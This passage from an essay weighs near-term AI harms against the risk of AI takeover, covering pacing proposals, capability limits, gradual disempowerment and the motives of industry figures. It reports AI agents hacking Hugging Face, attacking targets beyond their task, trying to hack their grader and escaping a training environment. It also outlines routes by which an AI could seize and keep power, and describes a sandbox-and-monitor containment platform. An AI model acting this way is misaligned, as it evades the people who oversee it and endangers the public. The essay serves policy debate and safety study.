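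The best reason for urgency in Mollick's account is that many firms may not yet have decided how to use AI. He says most of the chief executives he talks to "don't know what to do with this technology", and few want pure automation, because any rival can also dismiss its staff and buy the same software. If he is right, a modest policy now could influence decisions that would be expensive to reverse once firms have reorganised around them. His evidence is his own conversations with executives, and he gives no figures.

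AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes a more theoretical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp state that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the "outsized attention" that ideas such as superintelligence receive while highly capable systems already in use need governing. Much of their criticism targets longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

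People who put near-term problems first accuse those who talk about AGI of treating its arrival as settled. They argue that policymakers who accept this ask only how to make such systems share human values, and stop asking which kinds of AI people want, who should build them and under what limits. Policymakers then plan around AGI as a given, when their policies could have influenced whether anyone builds it.

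Müller and Spielkamp's second objection is to expected-loss calculations that include future generations. In a hypothetical case where a trillion people could live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today. Even a 0.01% chance is equivalent to losing 100 million. The number of future people is so large that the risk outweighs any present injustice, almost regardless of its probability. Yet nobody has measured that probability. Müller and Spielkamp point out that estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials, as the chance of a coin landing heads does.

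They add that these calculations look neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but that the method favours an ethics that sums benefits and harms. Under an ethics based on rights, gains elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of someone's basic rights.

These are serious objections to a priority that depends on the far future. They matter less to someone who thinks AI systems could escape human control within a few years and endanger people alive now, because that person doesn't need to count future generations. A 1% chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The objection that the 1% is a guess applies whether or not future generations are counted.

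Müller and Spielkamp would rather have governments and researchers study how particular systems affect particular people. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights, and it has investigated data centres, algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. It also examined AI developers' safeguards against election misinformation around regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland. It found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates, a problem that developers can act on.

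### The argument they share

Neither group sets out its full reasoning as a formal argument, but much of what they say fits the following one:

1. People can observe near-term problems and find out who suffers from them.
2. They can therefore test remedies, and drop the ones that fail.
3. Companies, courts and regulators learn from this work and handle the next problem better.
4. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are weak, and nobody can test a remedy against an event that has never happened.
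5. Leaders should therefore spend their limited time and money on near-term problems first.

Present harm from AI is easier to verify than harm from underuse. When a safeguard fails to recognise a candidate, anyone can repeat the test. But when an unused AI program would have caught a patient's illness earlier, neither the patient nor the doctor knows. Leaders who put underuse first have to estimate what would have happened if AI had been used, because they can't observe it. That estimate is still easier to check than a forecast of AI takeover.

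Medicine has good examples of the second step. Doctors often stop using an AI program that interrupts them with too many alerts. Pagallo and colleagues describe a team that recorded how often such a program issued alerts and how often doctors adopted it. After the team changed the program in response to the doctors' feedback, it issued alerts less often and more doctors used it. All of this happened while the hospital continued treating patients.

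Huang's comparison with cars supports the third step, and so does AlgorithmWatch's hope that today's decisions will leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". But engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes, and no crash threatened society's ability to learn from it. The comparison works for AI if failures stay small enough to learn from. People who put takeover first think the worst failure would be too large for that, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

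The fourth step has become less true in 2026, because people have now seen small losses of control. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Nvidia itself released the Open Agent Safety Platform, which is meant to prevent such incidents. According to Hong, the platform launched on 28 September and has two main parts. OpenShell runs an AI agent in an isolated environment that restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate processors, and can cut it off within milliseconds if it tries to leave that environment. An Nvidia vice-president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach.

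That is Nvidia's own assessment of its product, but others can test it. Work on containing today's agents therefore meets the standard both groups set, because people can observe the problem, try a remedy and learn from the result. A leader who accepts their argument should treat this work as a near-term priority alongside misinformation, jobs and adoption. The argument still counts against spending on takeover itself, since containment that works on today's agents might not work on far more capable ones, and nobody can test that yet.

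The earlier steps don't fully support the conclusion. Weak forecasts leave the probability of a takeover unknown, so it could be high. The argument also rests on the factual assumption that time and money spent on takeover risk would otherwise go to near-term problems. Mollick raises this as a worry. Müller and Spielkamp support it with examples of funding. They report, for instance, that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That does not prove that the money would otherwise have gone to near-term problems.

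### Where the groups disagree

People who agree that near-term problems come first can still differ on what those problems are and what to do about them:

| | Problem to tackle first | Preferred response | View of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Fear that keeps people and firms from using AI | Existing laws, safety engineering | "0% chance" by 2030 |
| Nadella | AI whose benefits do not spread | Wide adoption, deliberate pacing | Human control is a condition of building AI at all |
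| Mollick | Effects on jobs, schools and health | Policy that favours augmentation | A proper thing to worry about |
| AlgorithmWatch | Harm to rights, concentrated power | Accountability under democratic rules | Serious, but impossible to calculate |

Only Huang denies the danger outright. The others think takeover or extinction deserves some concern, so an argument against Huang's 0% estimate does not defeat the case for putting near-term problems first.

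The sharpest disagreement is over regulation. Huang says governments should deal with actual harm, and AlgorithmWatch similarly calls for addressing "concrete harms". But Huang thinks existing laws can handle such harm and that governments should enforce them against companies before writing new ones for AI. AlgorithmWatch wants new safeguards to correct what it sees as an imbalance of power between companies and the people their systems affect. Suppose a bank's AI program turns down loan applicants from one district. Huang could say that discrimination is already illegal and the applicants can sue. AlgorithmWatch could reply that the applicants may never find out why the bank refused them unless a law requires the bank to assess the program and disclose what it finds.

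Not all writers on underuse side with Huang here. Floridi and colleagues list clumsy regulation among the causes of underuse, but they also think the public will accept AI only if people understand how the law protects them and how to get redress. Pagallo and colleagues think the effect depends on the rule. Strict liability can deter doctors from using AI, and a law that needs constant revision can hold the technology back, but clear rules help professionals foresee their legal risks. Regulation can therefore reduce underuse in some cases. For example, a doctor who avoids an AI program because nobody knows who would pay for a mistake might start using it once a law settles the question.

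The groups also disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Huang calls the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense", according to Axios, and considers it alarmist, like predictions of human extinction. Nadella expects "a lot of displacement" but believes firms can manage it by reorganising work around people and AI together. Mollick considers the effect on jobs an urgent matter for policy and a leading reason to stop dwelling on extinction.

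Google and AlgorithmWatch also disagree about data centres. Google's agenda calls for investment in AI infrastructure on the grounds that many people would miss AI's benefits without it. AlgorithmWatch considers data centres a present harm and investigates how their expansion affects nearby communities. Müller and Spielkamp ask whether the promised technical solutions would help with local problems such as water use.

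### Who gains from each view

People who warn of AI catastrophe and people who dismiss it have both been accused of saying what suits their business. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, makes the fullest version of this accusation against AI developers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares the developers with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new way to draw attention away from present harm, by warning of an enormous future danger.

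Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models. He writes that none of them kept to it. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and praised voluntary rules in the same speech. She later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

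We would expect this sequence if the warnings were a strategy, but it also fits other explanations. AI improved rapidly between 2021 and 2023, which may have changed officials' minds. An executive who sincerely wanted a pause might still have refused to stop alone while competitors carried on. People with no AI product to protect, including many academic researchers, also gave warnings. Kayser-Bril presents no internal document or witness showing what the executives intended, and he thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked than secretly agreed on it.

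Huang makes a similar charge from the opposite side, and his version keeps changing. In July he suggested that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", as Axios reported. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Ten days later, on CBS, he said that the people who warn of doom want relief from existing laws, but he also said, "I don't know what their motives are". These accusations need not conflict, because special rules for AI that replaced general law could both favor a company and free it from existing laws.

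Huang has an obvious interest in fast growth and light regulation. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book", a trader's phrase for promoting one's own investments, but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Nvidia can also profit from fear of AI, because defending computer systems against rogue agents takes chips. It launched a safety platform 18 days after Huang accused the cybersecurity industry of creating a problem to sell the solution.

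Software companies likewise gain from warnings that AI is underused. Nadella says that diffusion is everything, and wider diffusion would bring Microsoft more customers. Campaigners have interests too. Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources, and organisations like theirs might receive some of that money if donors changed their priorities.

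People who reject the charge against AI developers reply that leaders of several of the largest technology firms dismissed the risk for years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. If frightening the public were good for the technology business in general, these men would also have had reason to do it.

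The reply is convincing against the idea that large technology companies invented the risk together. It is less convincing when applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from those of a company that sells chips or advertising. A start-up that calls its product dangerously powerful may impress investors, and it may find strict rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals do.

OpenAI's conduct over the years is hard to reconcile with any simple account of its motives. Altman wrote in February 2015, before the company existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2024, when OpenAI had become far more valuable, he published an essay on the coming age of AI that did not mention extinction. That same year OpenAI, like Google and Meta, opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements. A company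 that spread fear to obtain regulation would be unlikely to oppose it. A cynic could answer that OpenAI could issue warnings without accepting any limits on its work.

People in the same company, with much the same commercial interests, also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction while Nadella was playing down AGI. Microsoft's AI division argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that "containment is necessary", and asks how anyone will control a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. It adds that "we simply don't know what might emerge" from systems that constantly improve themselves.

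In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he added. An employee who gives up a job at a leading AI company has less to gain from hype than one who stays, so the resignation is some evidence that Coxon is sincere. But sincere people can be wrong about AI, including sincere optimists such as Huang.

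A speaker's motives affect how much a listener should learn from a statement. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears an executive warn of it. If the executive would give the warning with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, because warnings help the business, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 10%. If the executive would give it with 90% probability when the danger was real but only 30% when it was not, the warning is three times as likely when the danger is real, so the odds rise to 3 to 9 and the probability to 25%.

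Proof that a speaker has a selfish motive for a warning can at most bring the listener back to 10%. It gives no reason to go lower, because a warning the speaker would have given whether or not the danger was real is not evidence of safety. Likewise, if a chip maker would deny the danger in either case, the denial should neither reassure nor alarm anyone. To move from 10%, the listener needs evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word, such as what AI agents do when outsiders test them.

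## The case for putting takeover first

In September 2026, several people who build the most capable AI systems publicly warned that such systems could escape human control and kill everyone. They want companies and governments to deal with the danger before it arrives, even though nobody can say how likely it is. Their employers have begun to slow down in small ways but continue to build the technology.

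### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

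Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

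Hubinger was talking about extinction from future AI systems, not takeover. *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting by the Ukrainian human-rights group ZMINA, reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

His 10% is a personal judgement, like Hinton's estimate. His statement that Anthropic has no plan is stronger evidence because, as head of alignment science, he is well placed to know. Insiders can still be wrong about what comes next. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

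Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. He had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. He argues that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

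Amodei proposes deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI without stopping it, which he calls pacing. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its models and training process. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

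Altman answered the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed on the need for pacing, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same access. By that night, the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed (*‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh, 2026).

On 23 September Amodei and Altman warned the United Nations Security Council about the risks of AI. "We could lose control of the future to AI", Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing and for addressing loss of control and misuse. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲*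 (2026), he applied this to estimates of 10%, 1% and even 0.1%. He also said that companies should not train a model without a very strong argument that people can control it.

### The steps of November 2026

Both companies made more specific proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, stop AI from improving itself without limit, and pace development at the frontier. Anthropic also took voluntary steps, such as delaying its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

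As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to set a longer waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a stronger one.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median results:

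| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

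The delayed training run gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the time gained, but even double the estimate would be under a week. The estimates for waiting periods assume that a developer applies them throughout the period of rapid AI progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. For the 60–90-day waiting period, the group also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

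These figures measure how long the steps postpone the danger and leave out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its engineers fix a serious security flaw in that time, the delay could help more than a postponement of two or three days suggests. But it provides little of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on capability instead. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that keeping people in control is the reason both to build AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. They want AI labs to agree on capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

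In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

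A limit that sets no number and has no inspector does not yet restrain anyone. OpenAI's conduct in September is better evidence that it will give something up for safety. By its own account, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a training environment.

### How an AI system could take and keep power

The argument for putting takeover first begins with the claim that capable AI systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the model may learn something other than what they meant to teach. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Amodei sees the attempt on the grader in the Hugging Face incident as an example of this.

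Bengio particularly emphasizes this claim. He thinks the danger comes largely from building agents, systems that have goals and act on them. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. If such a system proved useful enough to replace agents, people could have many of AI's benefits with much less risk of takeover. But companies are selling agents now, and customers want software that completes tasks.

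An unintended aim becomes a takeover only if the AI can gain power that people cannot take back. Hinton stresses this part of the argument, saying that more control helps with almost any goal, so an AI may seek it without being told to. He also points out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His usual exception is a baby controlling its mother, and in 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct towards people.

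Hinton's comparison is suggestive, but intelligence alone does not give a system power. An AI needs computers and electricity, which people currently supply. To stay in power, it would have to copy itself to machines its makers do not control, persuade or pay people to help it, or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. The botnet Amodei fears would be a limited version of the first route, since it would spread across the internet and be hard to remove.

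### Why safeguards would have to come first

Those who put takeover first also claim that safeguards take years to develop and must be ready before dangerous systems exist. Suppose safeguards take four years to develop and dangerous systems are three years away. If work starts today, the safeguards will be a year late, and slowing AI development by a year would close the gap. If leaders wait two years for clearer evidence, the safeguards will be three years late, and a one-year slowdown will no longer be enough.

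Bengio and Hinton both stress this need to prepare. In a 2024 article in *Science*, they and other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Laws take time too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. But in four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

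People can also slow AI too early, as Amodei thinks they would have done in 2023. His case for slowing down now therefore depends on a window in which models are capable enough for researchers to learn something useful from them but not yet capable enough to take over. Lifland doubts that Amodei's window is long enough. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably needed too.

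People would also be unable to apply the lessons of a takeover, whereas engineers learned from crashes how to build safer cars. This is the strongest reason to treat takeover differently from misinformation or job losses.

People might still learn enough from smaller failures in time. The Hugging Face incident persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown and led both companies to change how they work. If AI gets more dangerous gradually, each failure could prompt better safeguards before the next one. That becomes less likely if AI can rapidly improve itself, because the next serious failure might involve a far more capable system. This is partly why the speed of self-improvement matters so much in this debate.

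The argument holds even for someone who thinks takeover is unlikely. Suppose a sceptic sees a 50% chance that advanced AI will develop harmful aims, a 50% chance that AI with such aims could gain lasting power, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail to stop it. The chance of all three is 12.5%. A firmer sceptic who puts each at 20% arrives at 0.8%. Altman would call both results unacceptable. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, and wants to make it "very small".

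Even if a risk is unacceptable, its priority also depends on how much difference extra effort would make and what else the same money and attention could achieve. Many advocates of pacing answer that permanent loss of control would be far worse than the burden of preparing for it. That is a plausible defence of evaluators and security work, which cost little compared with what companies spend on building AI. It is harder to apply to a slowdown of many years, which would also postpone AI's benefits.

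### Jobs, misuse and the promised benefits

The leaders who warn about takeover seldom call near-term problems unimportant. In his September essay, Amodei lists economic disruption and the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control. At the UN, Altman treated the concentration of power in one person, company or country as being as serious a danger as losing control. Both give misinformation less attention, and it is not on Amodei's list.

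Both also see enormous potential benefits in AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he writes that failing to build AI would deprive humanity of such advances. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects "widespread flourishing" but warns that it is not guaranteed. Both men therefore have reason to worry about missing these benefits, which is part of Huang's concern.

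Pacing AI development is compatible with using AI more widely, up to a point. A government could limit the training of more powerful models while helping hospitals adopt existing ones. The two goals conflict when a benefit requires more capable AI. If curing a disease requires a model that nobody has built, people who have it could die because of a year's delay. Amodei accepts some delay because he thinks building AI too fast is reckless, and he expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown.

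### Why they keep building

Critics ask why anyone who believes these warnings would keep building AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation suddenly raised this question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Amodei himself has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and few industries would be allowed to sell a product that its own makers considered this dangerous.

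The companies mainly cite competition as their reason for not pausing. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI likewise says that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

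Amodei also claims that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by taking part in it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure.

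The argument from competition is right about a single company. If a rival is one month behind, a company that stops alone delays the most capable AI by about a month. But every company in the race can reason this way, and if they all act on it, nobody slows down. The argument also assumes that a company doesn't affect how fast its rivals move. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's presence makes its rivals move six months faster, its good example must do more for safety than six extra months of safety work would.

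Mowshowitz accepts that other labs copy Anthropic's better practices, but he argues that this isn't worth that much, because they also copy its rush towards superintelligence and even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but thinks a leading company has more influence.

Competition does not excuse a company for resisting rules that bind everyone, because such rules would remove the disadvantage of slowing down. The companies' record on this has improved. OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024, but Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both it and Anthropic endorsed this year's open letter from lab employees in favour of being able to pace development. Supporting a principle is easy, however, and the companies have yet to show that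 they will accept a law that costs them revenue.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, suggests that calls for pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading labs, which need time to deal with imbalances that their rapid progress has created.

Altman's standard is especially hard to reconcile with OpenAI's work. If a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable, OpenAI must either believe that each model it trains carries a smaller risk or be taking a risk its chief executive rejects. It could say that today's models are far safer than the superintelligence he was warning about. That would justify training the current generation, but not a more capable one until OpenAI has a very strong argument that people can control it.

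Some people who accept the whole argument for putting takeover first reject the companies' reply. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Coxon concluded that he should leave his job, and did. The companies may therefore be acting inconsistently, but that doesn't make their warnings false, since people who have stopped building AI give the same warnings.

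## The view that near-term harms and loss of control are linked

Some researchers think the harm AI already does could make a loss of control more likely or harder to recover from. They therefore think it is a mistake to rank near-term problems against takeover, whereas people who prioritize one or the other mostly see the two as competing for leaders' attention. If these researchers are right, a leader who works on misinformation or jobs also helps address the risk of takeover. How much this helps depends on the strength of the links, which nobody has measured.

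*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that today's research, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who worry about the distant future therefore have reason to care about the present, and people who work on immediate problems can use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risks. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), quotes the paper's point that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions people make now may limit their choices later. For example, a welfare office that replaces its caseworkers with software this year cannot easily go back to human decisions if the software proves faulty.

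### False information and the response to a catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways existing AI could raise the chance of a catastrophe. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond, even if it is not catastrophic itself. A common example is a war between great powers, which could push them to build or use nuclear and biological weapons.

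False information could work in a similar way:

1. Companies that live on advertising use AI to choose what people see online, and tune it to hold their attention.
2. Angry and emotional content holds attention well, so people see more of it, grow more polarised and spread more falsehoods.
3. Politicians become less willing to compromise, and the public loses trust in political institutions.
4. Governments then struggle to pass laws against serious dangers, and fewer people follow official advice in an emergency.

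Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's best example is COVID-19. The response depended on people wearing masks, staying at home and getting vaccinated, while false stories about all three circulated on social media. They also warn of a "liar's dividend", which lets someone dismiss true and damaging evidence as an AI-made fake.

False information has a weaker link to AI takeover than to pandemics. Millions of people help spread or stop a virus, but a fairly small number of engineers and officials would probably deal with an AI agent that had escaped onto the internet. False information could still do damage if it had already led voters to reject safety laws, or if officials mistook a true report of the escape for a fake. When Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss AI that escapes human control, their example is an arms race in which states or companies neglect safety to get ahead.

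Invented numbers can illustrate how much such a link would matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI agents escape in a way that could become permanent, and a 20% chance that governments then fail to stop them in time. The chance of a permanent loss of control is then 2%. If widespread misinformation raises the chance that governments fail to 25%, the total rises to 2.5%. Ending misinformation altogether would therefore reduce the risk by only a fifth.

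Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no such figures. They also set aside AI's benefits, so their paper doesn't establish whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. The route also requires false information to change what many people believe or do, and researchers dispute whether it does.

### Small harms that add up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

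Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. People who no longer trust the news or each other riot, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that a society might survive any one of these problems but not all of them together.

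One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but most economies recovered, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage. In the 2040 scenario, recovery fails because the thought experiment assumes that governments can no longer work together.

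Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex, and says researchers should therefore look for warning signs and test the idea in simulations. Until they do, it will be hard to say whether a particular wave of layoffs or deepfakes has brought a collapse closer.

This story links near-term harms to existential risk but not to takeover, because it doesn't end with an AI system in charge. A person could find it convincing and still think takeover very unlikely.

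### Giving up control for the sake of productivity

Productivity is the near-term concern most closely linked to takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society simply by adopting AI wherever it works better than they do. This passive loss of control could become as permanent as a takeover by force.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies and governments serve people at all. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of its spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse an order.

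AI could remove that need in stages:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more kinds of work, including management decisions. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so they have less to spend and a strike no longer threatens anyone.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with states that live on oil revenue and can afford to ignore the public.
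4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of still more automation.
5. People can no longer direct resources or change what institutions do, even if elections continue.

In a hypothetical example of the first stage, two insurers each settle a million claims a year with AI and pay people to check the results at €8 a claim. If one stops checking, it saves €8 million a year and can cut its prices. The other must then do the same or lose customers. Neither company's managers wanted to take people out of the decision. Customers may also be better off if the software makes fewer mistakes than tired checkers.

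The danger in this account could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without deceiving anyone or seeking power. It therefore differs from the danger of rogue agents that worries Amodei and Hinton, and research on making individual systems follow instructions would not be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route from lost jobs to lost autonomy, and concludes that managing the risk would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

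The early stages of disempowerment could also look like success. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people grow richer but have less and less say. In the "absolute" kind, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A finance minister who tracked only output per hour would see improvement for most of this process.

### Whether people would resist

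Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that limits the harm. People who lose their jobs or their influence would organise, and some would fight. Jedlička thinks it implausible that whole societies would fail to reflect on what was happening to them.

Recent events give this objection some support, since the heads of several AI companies publicly backed slower development within days of Coxon's resignation. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, but argued that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so people who tried to use one of the three to correct another might fail. Resistance also gets harder with time, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.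 Both sides therefore have reason to think the early years of adoption matter most.

Jedlička argues that people might react so strongly to the expectation of superhuman AI that their reaction would cause a crisis, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. He therefore doesn't conclude that resistance would make AI safe. If such a crisis, which he calls a "social singularity", did happen, the way leaders talk about takeover could do harm long before any AI was able to take over.

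### Using AI well as preparation

Some present uses of AI can also help with future risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have many uses in planning and coordinating responses to catastrophes. In computer security, it can monitor networks and detect intruders, although they see persuasive reasons to think attackers have the advantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that represent people's interests in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. Using too little AI may therefore reduce safety as well as output, because a power company that avoids AI will still face attackers who use it.

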